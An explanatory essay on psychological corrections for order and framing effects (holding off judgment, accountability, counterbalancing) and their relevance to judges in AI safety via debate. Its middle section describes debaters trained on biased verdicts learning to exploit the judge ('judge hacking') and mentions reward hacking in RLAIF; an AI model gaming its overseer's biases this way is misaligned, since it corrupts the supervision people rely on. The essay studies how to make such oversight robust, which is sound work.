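# Correcting order and framing effects in judgment: considering the opposite, accountability and frame switching, and their use in AI debate

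## Order effects, framing effects and the judge of a debate

An order effect is a change in a verdict caused only by the order in which a person hears the same arguments. A framing effect is a change in a verdict caused by describing the same options in different words. Psychologists and economists have documented both and tested ways of correcting them. These corrections might also help with AI debate, in which some AI safety researchers want people or weaker AI systems to supervise strong AI systems by judging debates between the strong systems. That supervision would be unreliable if the judge's verdict depended on who spoke last.

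Order effects include primacy, where the earliest material gets too much weight, and recency, where the latest does. In 1925 the psychologist Frederick Hansen Lund gave college students two documents arguing opposite sides of a controversial issue, one after the other. The first document influenced them more, whichever side it argued. By 1950 another experimenter had found the opposite, and later studies have found both effects. Which one appears seems to depend, among other things, on whether people revise their opinion after each argument or form it once at the end. Because the direction varies, subtracting a fixed amount from the first speaker's score can't correct a verdict for order effects.

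The standard example of a framing effect is the Asian disease problem from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked 152 people, mostly students, to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease that would probably kill 600 people. Programme A would save 200 of them. Programme B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose A. A second group of 155 read the same story with the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under programme C, 400 people would die. Under programme D, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. In this group, only 22 per cent chose C and 78 per cent chose D.

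A and C are the same programme, since saving 200 of 600 people means 400 die, and B and D are the same gamble. If the two groups were alike, at least half of respondents (72 minus 22 per cent) would have picked the sure programme under one wording and rejected it under the other. Each respondent saw only one version, so none had the chance to notice the inconsistency. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

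Their explanation is that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which depends on the wording, and that each additional life counts for a little less the further the outcome is from that point. When the options are described as lives saved, saving 200 people feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which favours the sure programme. When they are described as deaths, 400 deaths feel more than two thirds as bad as 600, which favours the gamble.

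The mistake is that the two choices are inconsistent with each other. Neither is wrong on its own, because there is no correct answer to whether to gamble with 600 lives. Tversky and Kahneman compare this to viewing two mountains, where which one seems taller should not change as the viewer walks around them.

### How a debate between AI systems runs

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea of using debate to supervise AI, as a way to train systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. The basic game has five steps.

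1. Two AI systems receive the same question, for example whether to interview a job candidate, with her CV attached.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. One side's win is the other side's loss, so each system trains to make its own win more likely.

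"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge would probably side with him. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when neither side can change the judge's mind with another statement. The judge sees only the line of argument on which the two sides most disagree, not a full list of considerations about Alaska and Bali. This keeps a debate short enough for a person to follow.

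The verdict serves mainly as a training signal. Over many debates, training rewards the behaviour that wins, and afterwards the system can state its answer without a debate. To save human time, Irving and colleagues also suggest training a separate model to predict the human judge's verdict and letting it decide most debates.

Later experiments have usually assigned the sides, so that one debater has to defend a false answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of one strong model each get three turns of at most 100 words, and the judge is either a person without expertise in the subject or a weaker model. The paper compares debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. In some training set-ups, such as reinforcement learning from AI feedback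 (RLAIF), the judge is always a model. One set of judge's instructions in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tells the judge to decide only whether a debater's original answer was correct, and to ignore persuasive language.

### Why the judge is the weak point

Debate depends on the claim, which Irving and colleagues present as empirical, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They support it with an analogy from complexity theory, in which a fixed algorithm H replaces the human judge. H takes a question q and the statements made about it, and returns 1 or 0. In a debate of two statements, Alice wins if she can find a statement x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every reply y that Bob could make. Longer debates alternate in the same way. With perfect play and a number of turns polynomial in the size of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE,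 the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. H itself can run in polynomial time because it only has to check the last step.

The proof assumes that H gives the right answer on that last step. If H returns 1 for some content in one wording or order and 0 for the same content in another, perfect play includes finding the wording or order that wins, and the debater with the true answer has no special advantage in that search. Irving and colleagues write that debate works if the judge's ability is above some threshold, and that it is an open question whether people are above it. They worry most about belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes.

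There is some direct evidence that order matters too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), human judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the true side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. The study used four detective stories, each with one fixed speaking order, so differences between the stories may explain some of the gap.

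A judge's weakness does more harm in training than in a courtroom. Random errors in the verdicts mostly cancel out over thousands of debates, but a systematic bias remains, and a system that learns from the verdicts can learn to exploit it. Carro and colleagues call this failure judge hacking. A model trained to predict the human's verdicts would presumably pick up the same bias. The people who run the debate can toss a coin to decide who speaks first, so that neither debater benefits from the order on average, though individual verdicts stay noisy. A coin toss doesn't correct for framing, because the debaters choose their own words and one may have learned that the judge prefers the wording "200 people will be saved".

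Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) write in *Confirmation bias* that the ideal judge would have no prior leaning on the question and would not know which side the supervised model favours. They doubt that real supervision will often meet these conditions. Someone employed to evaluate a system may well start out assuming it is good at most things, since otherwise nobody would pay to have it evaluated.

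Order and framing effects are a worse problem when the question concerns values or strategy. *AI safety via debate* acknowledges that one can believe debate works for telling a photograph of a cat from one of a dog and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) lists solving a system of equations and choosing between two immigration policies as questions to which debate could apply. A judge can easily tell who won the debate about the equations, so the most convincing answer is also the most accurate, but has nothing to check the winner against in the debate about immigration. The transcript there would not show whether the judge sided with the second speaker because she spoke second or because she had the better case.

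Strategy questions are a mixed case. For example, a city may have to choose between building a flood wall and moving the houses it would protect. The river's flood record and the price of concrete are matters of fact. But the city will only see the result of the option it picks, perhaps decades later, and the worth of a lost neighbourhood is a question of value.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran debates on questions of this sort, mostly moral dilemmas but also contested questions such as "Is Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) a threat to humanity?" They say they could not compute how often the judge was right. Before the debates, they dropped every question on which any of the four models they tested failed to keep its stance when the question was paraphrased. This left 145 of the original 300.

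### Two tests for a correction

There are two ways to say that a correction worked, and they come apart.

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match a known right answer, so it can be measured on arithmetic, reading comprehension, detective stories with a known culprit, and forecasts whose date has passed.

Invariance requires only that the verdict stay the same when nothing but the order or wording changes. It can be tested without knowing the correct verdict, by running the case both ways and comparing the results.

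A judge who is always right is unaffected by the order and wording of the arguments, but passing tests of order and wording doesn't show that a judge is right. Someone who always votes for the status quo passes every such test, and so does a judge with a strong enough form of the belief bias that worries Irving and colleagues. Something like this may have happened in the 2025 experiment of Carro and colleagues. In their simultaneous debates, a language model judged each scenario 24 times, with different debaters and with the arguments in both orders, and agreement on which stance should win was 84.5 per cent. They read this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs strongly influenced its verdicts.

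Accuracy can also improve while the order effect grows. Suppose a judge is right 60 per cent of the time when the true side speaks first and 40 per cent when it speaks second. If a correction increases these figures to 90 and 60 per cent, average accuracy rises from 50 to 75 per cent, but the gap between the orders grows from 20 points to 30. Whether the correction is a success depends on how the verdicts will be used.

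When questions have right answers, checking whether a judge's verdicts change with the order of presentation gives a minimum number of errors, even without an answer key. Suppose a judge decides 100 yes-or-no questions in both orders and the verdict flips on 30 of them. Exactly one of the two verdicts on each of those 30 questions must be wrong, so at least 30 of the 200 verdicts are errors. The test doesn't show which verdict in each pair is wrong, and it can't detect errors on the other 70 questions, where the judge could be wrong both times.

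For questions with an answer key, both accuracy and invariance can be tested, and accuracy should count for more. For questions of pure value, only invariance can be tested, and passing that test shows that order and wording did not decide the verdict, but not that the verdict was good. For strategy questions, accuracy can be tested on the factual parts and invariance on the whole. Showing that a correction works on questions with a key and then applying it to questions without one may be the best option available, but this assumes that people go wrong in the same way on both, which an experiment that uses only questions with a key cannot check.

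Even the invariance test needs care when the sides of a debate speak in turn. The second speaker replies to the first, so swapping them changes what they say as well as when they say it. In the first experiment in *AI safety via debate*, two agents argued over the identity of a handwritten digit by taking turns to reveal single pixels to an image classifier, which acted as the judge. The classifier received the revealed pixels but not their sequence, so it could not have had an order effect. Yet in the six-pixel game, when the liar did not have to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest agent won 81.5 per cent of the time moving second and 67.4 per cent moving first, because the second mover could reply. The 2026 debates of Carro and colleagues avoid this problem by having both sides write each round at the same time, so the experimenters can show the same text in either order.

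Framing effects are harder to test for than order effects. Anyone can check by subtraction that the two versions of the Asian disease problem are equivalent, but two descriptions of an immigration policy almost never are. If one mentions border security and the other mentions separated families, a judge who answers them differently may be responding to a real consideration that one description left out. A framing test on a value question therefore needs a good argument that the two wordings describe the same options.

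The corrections that psychologists and economists have tried work at different points in the judging. The judge can hold off forming a view until both sides have finished. Accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's judgment, changes what the judge prepares for, and it has strengthened some biases and weakened others. Considering the opposite means asking how the contrary conclusion could be true. Recchia and colleagues based one of their experiments on older findings that this reduces confirmation bias. In a debate, the opponent supplies the counterarguments instead. To reduce framing effects, people have tried restating the question in another frame before answering it, and showing respondents their own contradictory choices so that they can resolve them. Counterbalancing does not try to change how the judge thinks. One or two judges decide the case in both orders or both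 wordings, and a rule combines the verdicts. This almost guarantees that the combined verdict does not depend on order or wording, but it will still lean the wrong way if the judge does so in both orders.

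## Holding off judgment until both sides have been heard

The simplest of these corrections is to tell the judge to keep an open mind until both sides have finished. This advice assumes that bias starts when a person forms an early opinion. There is good evidence that early opinions do bias judgment, but much less evidence that waiting removes the bias.

### What a first leaning does to later evidence

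Someone who has heard only one side usually leans towards it. Until she decides, she interprets new information as more favourable to whichever option is ahead than she otherwise would, which psychologists call predecisional distortion. *Biased Interpretation of Evidence by Mock Jurors* (Carlson and Russo, 2001) reports that mock jurors who had already formed a tentative verdict interpreted the evidence as fitting it, while jurors without one interpreted the same evidence differently.

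The effect can reinforce itself. A juror who thinks the defendant is probably guilty hears an ambiguous witness as mildly incriminating, which makes her more confident, so the next ambiguous witness sounds even worse. The side that spoke first can therefore gain from evidence that favours neither side.

Some evidence is easier to explain away than other evidence. In the experiments in *Elasticity in evaluations of criminal evidence*, law students gave a preliminary judgment about a murder suspect's guilt and then received either a DNA result or a witness statement, which agreed or disagreed with that judgment. *Law and order effects* (Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, 2022) reports that students felt less discomfort when DNA contradicted them than when a witness did. The paper's explanation is that a DNA result leaves little room for interpretation, so the students changed their minds and the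 conflict went away. A witness is easier to doubt, which lets people keep their opinion. Most arguments about immigration policy probably leave room for interpretation, as a witness statement does.

Kruglanski and Freund (1983) explain the same stubbornness by arguing that a person "freezes" on her current judgment when she wants to be done with the question or has no capacity left to think about it, and from then on discounts whatever does not fit. Time pressure causes this freezing, and they found stronger primacy in people who had to judge in a hurry. Tiredness seems to have a similar effect. *Order effects in assessments of sporting ability*, Smith's (2009) doctoral thesis at the University of Chichester, describes an experiment in which students who had just sat an exam showed more primacy in judging a job applicant than students who had not. A person who judges forty AI debates in an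 afternoon may be similarly tired.

### Luchins's warnings and interruptions

In 1957 the psychologist Abraham Luchins tried to get rid of primacy. His participants read two paragraphs about the same person, one describing friendly, outgoing behaviour and the other shy, withdrawn behaviour, and then rated that person's personality. The paragraph they read first had more influence on their ratings.

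Luchins then warned some groups, before they read anything, that people tend to hold on to their first opinion of someone even when later actions contradict it. He let them discuss the idea and told them to suspend judgment until they had read everything. Other groups received this warning between the two paragraphs, and others did simple arithmetic at that point instead. Primacy weakened in all of these groups. Luchins thought the interruptions worked because readers no longer took the two paragraphs as a single description, and that arithmetic made an especially sharp break because it had nothing to do with the person.

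Smith points out that Luchins ran no significance tests, and that phrases such as "weakening primacy" leave it unclear whether his readers became even-handed or came to favor the second paragraph. Smith's own work gives some reason to suspect the latter, since people showed recency when he interrupted a series of video clips halfway through with an unrelated task. Warnings have a slightly better record. In a 2008 study that Smith cites, telling football coaches about the primacy bias eliminated it.

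### The belief-adjustment model

By 1992 the literature was a mess. Hogarth and Einhorn collected 76 experiments on order and counted 36 with primacy, 35 with recency and five with neither. Their paper, *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, offers a model that tries to account for both results. A person holds a current belief, which serves as an anchor, and adjusts it as evidence arrives. Smith gives the basic formula as

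S_k = S_{k−1} + w_k [s(x_k) − R]

Here S_k is the belief after k pieces of evidence, S_{k−1} is the belief just before the latest piece, s(x_k) is how strong that piece seems to the judge, R is the reference point she measures it against, and w_k is the weight she gives it.

When she is judging whether a claim is true, belief runs from 0 to 1, evidence runs from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for), and R is 0. The weight she gives new evidence depends on her current belief, S_{k−1}. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe this as a contrast or surprise effect, in which negative evidence lowers a strong belief more than a weak one and positive evidence raises it less. The weight on negative evidence is αS_{k−1} and the weight on positive evidence is β(1 − S_{k−1}), where α and β measure her sensitivity to each kind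 and are at most 1.

A hypothetical judge with full sensitivity (α = β = 1) starts at 0.5, hears one argument of strength +0.6 and one of strength −0.6, and revises her belief after each.

| Order | Start | After the first argument | After the second argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 0.50 | 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| Against, then for | 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

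The two arguments are equally strong, yet the judge ends up doubting the claim if she hears them in one order and believing it if she hears them in the other. The last speaker wins because the first argument leaves her belief at a point where the opposing argument can move it further than the first one did.

The gap between the two orders is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, which is 0.6 × 0.6. In general, if the arguments for and against have strengths a and b, and sensitivity is full, the two final beliefs differ by ab, whatever the starting belief. So order affects a judge who begins with a strong opinion as much as one who begins with none, and the gap is largest when both sides argue well. Training that made both debaters more persuasive would make the order matter more to a judge like this. The order of two arguments on the same side doesn't affect her final belief.

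This pattern has some experimental support. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency effects when the evidence conflicted, and stronger ones when the conflicting items were further apart in value. These effects persisted even after training meant to help participants understand the task.

### Why judging only at the end can produce primacy

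Now suppose the same judge actually waits until she has heard both arguments. She stays at 0.5, averages +0.6 and −0.6 to get 0, and remains at 0.5 whichever argument comes first. People who recommend suspending judgment have this process in mind.

Hogarth and Einhorn think that a judge who arrives with no opinion often takes the first piece of evidence as her anchor instead, then makes one adjustment for all the later evidence combined. Imagine a coach who watches eight clips of a player, four worth 8 out of 10 and four worth 2, and rates him once at the end. The fair rating is the average, 5. If the good clips come first, her anchor is 8 and the other seven clips average about 4.6. Moving halfway towards that average puts her at 6.3. If the poor clips come first, her anchor is 2, the rest average about 5.4, and she ends at 3.7. To reach 5 in both orders, she would have to move seven eighths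 of the way, so any smaller adjustment leaves some primacy effect.

Hogarth and Einhorn's count of past experiments roughly fits this. Of the 54 experiments that asked for a single judgment at the end, 34 found primacy, 15 found recency and five found no effect. Of the 22 that asked for a judgment after each item, 20 found recency.

The 15 exceptions matter to anyone who wants to use the advice. Hogarth and Einhorn distinguish when a person gives an answer from how she processes the evidence. An experimenter can stop people from announcing a view halfway through but can't stop them from forming one. When the material is complex, it is hard to hold it all in mind until the end, so people update as they go and report only the final result. Of the 13 experiments with complex material and a single final judgment, eight showed recency and three showed primacy.

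As critics have noted, these categories are loose. Hogarth and Einhorn called a series short if it had 2 to 12 items and long if it had 17 or more, because past studies happened to fall into those ranges. They counted the evidence in one jury experiment as simple partly because participants had only ten seconds to read each item. Boundaries this flexible often make it possible to fit the model to a result after the fact. Still, a debate usually consists of a few long and difficult speeches, and for that kind of material Hogarth and Einhorn predict recency whether or not the judge waits.

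### Testing the advice

Smith tested the timing of judgments with 240 club players of ultimate frisbee. They watched eight clips of a player catching and throwing, ordered either from his best attempts to his worst or in reverse. Those who rated him once at the end showed primacy, as the anchoring account implies. Rating him after every clip removed the effect but did not produce recency, which Smith had expected when players gave a full set of ratings each time. One group watched the clips with 12-second pauses but gave no ratings in between, and Smith concluded from the comparison that judging, rather than the extra time, removed the order effect.

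That is the opposite of the usual advice, since the people who held off were the ones with the bias. But it may not travel far. In an earlier study with football clips, by Greenlees and colleagues (2007), primacy appeared even when people rated the player after each clip, though they gave only one overall rating each time. And in Smith's second study, only players who scored high on motivation to think showed primacy when they judged at the end. If primacy came mainly from people freezing early to save effort, one would expect it in the others. (Making the raters accountable did not remove it either.)

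Legal experiments look more like a debate, because one side's evidence contradicts the other's. In *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017) ran two online mock trials about an employee accused of stealing from a company safe. Halfway through, they asked some participants which verdict they leaned towards, adding that the answer was not binding. This is close to a direct test of the advice to hold off judgment, because the question makes people judge before they have heard both sides.

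In the first trial, with 221 people, some heard the incriminating evidence first and others heard the two kinds mixed. The first group put the probability of guilt about ten points lower at the end, a recency effect. *Order as a Form of Persuasion*, an article for trial lawyers on the published version, reports that 32 per cent of that group convicted, against 40 per cent of the mixed group, but this difference could easily be chance. The interim question had no significant effect on the probability of guilt or the verdicts.

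The second trial, with 332 people, added a group that heard the exonerating evidence first. These are the fitted results for participants who answered the interim question:

| Evidence heard first | Leaned towards guilty halfway | Final estimated probability of guilt | Voted guilty at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating | 60.5% | 53.3% | 32.6% |
| Mixed | 26.7% | 59.5% | 45.0% |
| Exonerating | 11.9% | 64.1% | 57.6% |

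The ranking at the halfway point had completely reversed by the end. Engel and colleagues take this as good news, because it means that people who form a provisional view on incomplete evidence later correct for it. That seems too generous. If the correction had been the right size, the three rows would agree in the last two columns. Instead, the people who heard the incriminating evidence first ended up the least likely to convict, and that overshoot is a recency effect.

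Participants who had leaned towards guilty also gave final estimates 24 points higher than others who had heard the evidence in the same order. But the leanings weren't randomly assigned, so this may only mean that some people are more willing to convict. The same doubt applies to an older finding, cited in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, that mock jurors' tentative verdicts affected their final ones. A cleaner test is to compare people who answered the interim question with people who never saw it, and Engel and colleagues found no difference between them.

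Participants did show distortion in how they rated the evidence. Before the trial, they rated how much the kinds of clue used in the case would prove in everyday situations, such as how far a confident eyewitness establishes who brought a colleague flowers. After the verdict, they rated the clues in the case itself. Their ratings moved towards the verdict they chose by about 4 per cent of the scale in the first trial and 5 per cent in the second, whatever order they heard the evidence in. Some of this movement may be people justifying a decision they had already made, since the second ratings came after the verdict.

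The researchers also calculated that the evidence as a whole made the defendant more than 99.9 per cent likely to be guilty. By that standard, all three groups' estimates were far too low, and the closest group came closest because its bias happened to push its estimate towards guilt.

Maegherman and colleagues gave 407 law students a murder case in which police had arrested a man with a history of violence. The students read four pieces of evidence in two pairs, and rated the likelihood of guilt at the start and after each pair. The researchers expected early beliefs to persist, but found a recency effect, in which later evidence had more influence. Students who read the incriminating pair last ended at 52.5 out of 100, and those who read it first ended at 42.3. The order had no significant effect on whether they would convict. A yes-or-no verdict is a less sensitive measure, and a ten-point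 shift around the middle of the scale may move few people past their threshold for conviction.

Mixing the evidence did not clearly help. Two further groups got one incriminating and one exonerating item in each pair. The group whose last item was exonerating finished at 42.7, and the group whose last item was incriminating finished at 54.6. This difference deserves some caution because the main comparisons pooled the two groups, but it is at least as big as the difference between the groups that got each side's evidence in a block. The students didn't seem to notice the effect of order, and did not rate the later items as more important. Because every student gave three ratings, we can't tell from this experiment how they would have judged if they had waited until they had all the evidence.

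People can distort later evidence to fit their first impression and still favour whoever spoke last. Maegherman and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Charman and others that may explain how. Participants judged each new piece of evidence in the light of what came before, but did not reinterpret earlier evidence in the light of later evidence. When they combined everything into an overall judgment of guilt, however, the last piece counted for more. On this view, a first leaning makes a later opposing argument look weaker than it is, but the argument still gets too much weight for being recent. Which bias is stronger may vary from case to case.

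In the most recent test, *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) gave summaries of six real Polish criminal cases to 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training. Each summary had an incriminating half and an exonerating half. Participants rated guilt either only at the end or also after the first half. The final ratings showed clear recency, leaning towards whichever side came last, and rating guilt after the first half made this stronger. The researchers found no reliable sign that judges resisted either effect better than lay people, though with groups this small they could have missed a modest difference.

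Wojciechowski and colleagues explain the second result with the mathematics of quantum probability, without any claim about physics. In their model, a person who has read only the first half is undecided, and answering a question about guilt commits her fully to the answer she gives. When the second half then pushes her the other way, she ends up further in that direction than if nobody had asked. The standard Bayesian account of rational belief gives no reason why stating an opinion should change it.

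This disagrees with the Bonn experiment, where the interim question had no detectable effect and, if anything, went with a slightly smaller order effect. The margins of error in Bonn were wide enough to include a moderate effect in either direction. Participants in Bonn also made a non-binding choice between two verdicts, while those in Poland gave a ten-point rating. The Polish participants worked through booklets at home, unsupervised, although a supervised repeat with students produced the same two effects in its first session. Older studies don't resolve the disagreement. In a 1969 experiment by Stone, mock jurors who marked tentative verdicts after each side's case showed primacy. Yearsley and Pothos (2016) found that the more often people had to judge guilt along the way, the less likely they were to move from their initial belief.

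### Which order effect each timing invites

A judge who has to give a verdict after each side will most likely favour whoever spoke last, and the Polish study suggests that one interim verdict between the two sides can strengthen this effect. If she gives a single verdict at the end, the bias depends on the material. Simple items, such as personality traits or short clips, tend to produce primacy, which is stronger when she is tired or hurried. A few long and contradictory arguments tend to produce recency, probably because she updates her view as she hears them. Interrupting her before the second side starts also pushes towards recency. Telling her to wait therefore mostly affects which bias she has, and may not change the bias at all with the kind of material found in debates.

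Recency can't be assumed for AI debates, because the one direct result, from Liu and colleagues' detective stories, points if anything towards primacy. Debate judges can also usually reread the transcript, while the Bonn participants saw each piece of evidence only once. If recency comes partly from the last argument being easiest to remember, rereading should reduce it. When nobody can predict the direction of the order effect, judging a case in both orders is safer than telling judges when to decide.

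Experimenters can learn which argument changed a debate judge's opinion by asking for it after every turn. But being asked may lead her to a different final verdict from the one she would otherwise have given.

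## Telling judges beforehand that they must justify their verdict

Telling a judge that somebody will ask for her reasons might make her more careful, which telling her when to decide does not. This is accountability, and psychologists call it predecisional when she learns of it before she sees the evidence or takes a position. In the best-known experiment on accountability and order effects, it worked only when it was predecisional.

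### Tetlock's criminal case

In 1983 the psychologist Philip Tetlock had people read the evidence in a murder case and judge whether the defendant was guilty. Some read the incriminating evidence first and others the exonerating evidence first. Tetlock told one group beforehand that they would have to justify their judgment, and told another group only after they had read the evidence. A third group did not expect to justify their judgment.

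People who did not expect to have to justify their verdict showed a primacy effect, judging the defendant more likely to be guilty when the incriminating evidence came first. People who learned only after reading the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict showed the same effect. The order made no difference to people Tetlock had told before they read the evidence, and Tetlock and Boettger (1989) report in *Accountability* that these people also remembered the evidence better.

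The group that learned late is the most informative part of the design, because comparing it with the group told early shows that the early announcement probably changed how people took in the evidence. Both groups knew before giving a rating that they would have to defend it. If accountability had only made people move their ratings towards the middle of the scale, where a rating is easier to defend, the order effect would have shrunk in both groups, whatever people privately thought. It shrank only in the group told early.

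Tetlock calls the change preemptive self-criticism. Sluga's doctoral thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, *Hour of Judgment*, explains it with two motives that Tetlock ascribes to people who must answer to others: they want approval, and they want to think no harder than they have to. People who know what the questioner thinks can satisfy both motives by agreeing. Those who don't know have to prepare for objections from any side, so in the second half of the evidence they pay particular attention to facts that don't fit their first impression, because a critic might bring them up.

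Someone who learns only after reading that she must justify her verdict has already let her first impression colour the later evidence, and she has only her memory of that evidence to go back to. Extra effort may then go into finding reasons for the impression she already has, which is called defensive bolstering. A debate judge who still has the transcript could reread it, so a late announcement might help her more than it helped Tetlock's readers, but that is a guess.

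The criminal case had no known correct verdict, so it could test only whether the order of the evidence changed people's judgments. *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (Tetlock and Kim, 1987) used a task with right answers. Students saw how real people had answered 16 items of a personality questionnaire, then predicted the same people's answers to other items and said how confident they were. As in the 1983 study, some students learned beforehand that they would have to justify their predictions, some learned only after seeing the 16 answers, and some had nothing to justify. Students told beforehand predicted more accurately, and their confidence was closer to how often they were right. Students told afterwards did no better than those who had nothing to justify.

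Tetlock and Kim also scored the students' written descriptions of each person for integrative complexity, a 1 to 7 measure of how many viewpoints a written thought distinguishes and connects. The students told beforehand wrote more complex descriptions, and this statistically accounted for their gains in accuracy and confidence. That supports the idea that accountability works through more careful thought, but Tetlock and Kim did not assign students to think in a complex way, so some other difference could explain both the complex descriptions and the gains.

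Smith reports that accountability also removed order effects in two auditing studies. Kennedy (1993) told participants that somebody might review their audit judgments and might call them to a conference to explain them. Cushing and Ahlawat (1996) asked auditors to write to a senior partner with the reasons for their opinion. In both studies, people who had nothing to justify showed a recency bias, the opposite of the primacy bias that Tetlock removed. If accountability makes people attend more evenly to all the evidence, it should work against both.

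Kennedy's version would be easy to copy because it relied on the possibility of a review. Someone running a thousand debates could warn every judge of a possible review and question only a few of them, though it is unclear how small the chance of a review can get before judges stop caring. Cushing and Ahlawat's version doesn't show whether the senior partner mattered, since writing down one's reasons may help even if nobody reads them.

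### Lerner and Tetlock's conditions

In 1999 Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the experiments on accountability and concluded that it produces careful, self-critical thought only under fairly narrow conditions. The conditions are listed below, with what each would mean for a debate judge.

1. She learns that she is accountable before she forms an opinion. The announcement therefore has to come before the opening statements.
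2. She does not know the views of the person she answers to. If she does, agreeing is easier than thinking. An employee who judges debates for an AI company may guess that her employer would like its own model to look good.
3. That person cares about accuracy. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, give the example of forecasters who answer to an audience that rewards funny explanations. They would presumably write jokes.
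4. That person wants to know how she reached the verdict, and does not only care which verdict it was.
5. That person is reasonably well informed. A judge who expects an ignorant questioner only has to prepare for ignorant questions.
6. That person has a legitimate reason to ask. Otherwise she may treat the questions as an intrusion and put her effort into resisting them.

Well-informed questioners are hard to find for AI debate, which exists because some questions are too hard for the people available. But a questioner who knows no more about the subject than the judge can still ask her whether she answered the losing side's best argument, or why she gave so much weight to the last speech. Those are the questions that matter for order effects, so it may be easier to find a suitable questioner for reducing order effects than for improving accuracy in general.

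According to Lerner and Tetlock, accountability helps when people make mistakes because they paid too little attention and could have done better with the information they had. It has no effect when the task needs a formal rule they never learned, such as a rule of probability, because trying harder won't teach it to them. It can make judgments worse when the extra attention goes to irrelevant details, or when the biased choice is the easiest one to defend.

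Closer attention seems able to correct order effects, because the neglected evidence is there to read. It is less promising for framing effects, because a judge can study the sentence "200 people will be saved" for a long time and never consider the other wording unless she thinks of it herself. Sluga lists an experiment by the economist Vieider on whether accountability reduces the preference reversals that framing causes, alongside a dozen or so later studies of other biases, and concludes that most of them show accountability's potential to improve performance.

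In an interview with the journalist Julie Beck (2017), Tetlock said that accountability "virtually always influences how people make decisions, but it's not always good." He said that only specialised and carefully crafted forms of it have a good effect.

### Answering for the reasoning or for the result

Under process accountability, a judge must explain how she reached her verdict but isn't penalised if it turns out to be wrong, whereas under outcome accountability only the result counts. Lerner and Tetlock's fourth condition favours process accountability, as did most researchers at the time. They worried that answering for results makes people anxious, so that they think less flexibly and stick with failing decisions.

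Chang and colleagues compared accountability for process with accountability for accuracy in a ten-month forecasting tournament run for a US intelligence research agency. They randomly assigned 1,850 volunteers, working alone or in teams, to answer for one, the other or an equal mix of both. The questions were about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. All the volunteers first received the same forecasting training.

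Accuracy was easy to measure with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A 75 per cent forecast scores 0.125 if the event happens, and always answering 50 per cent to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

Half of the process score came from behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as how often people updated their forecasts and how many sources they linked to. The other half came from forecasters in another group. About 11 of them rated each written explanation on how useful the reasoning was and how well it applied the training.

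Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages. On a separate platform, they also compared people held accountable for accuracy with people who weren't held accountable for anything.

| What the forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 |
| Accuracy and process equally | 0.30 |
| Process | 0.33 |
| Accuracy (separate platform) | 0.28 |
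| Nothing (separate platform) | 0.41 |

The comparison with unaccountable forecasters is the weaker of the two because Chang and colleagues did not assign people to that group at random. These forecasters also received no training and no feedback on their results. The lack of training probably didn't matter, since accuracy-accountable forecasters did equally well without it, but the lack of feedback may have mattered a lot, because it is hard to improve without knowing one's results.

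The gap between the process and accuracy groups is more trustworthy because forecasters were randomly assigned to them. Over the ten months, individual forecasters in the two groups did about equally well on the early questions, but the accuracy group pulled ahead on later ones. Forecasters in the accuracy group got a score every time a question closed, while those in the process group got a monthly process score and had to wait until the end of the season for detailed accuracy results. So some of the accuracy group's advantage may come from better feedback, and the rest from being accountable for the result.

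The process group wrote more persuasive explanations. Other forecasters changed their forecasts 10.6 per cent of the time after reading them, against 8.2 per cent for explanations from the accuracy group. About 85 per cent of these changes improved the forecast, whichever group had written the explanation.

Chang and colleagues think that earlier experiments favoured process accountability because they lasted a single session, which gave people no time to learn from results, and used tasks with known best practices. Judging AI debates on questions of value differs from both those experiments and the tournament. The judges would work for months, as in the tournament, but nobody could ever tell them which verdicts had been right, so they could not be held accountable for outcomes.

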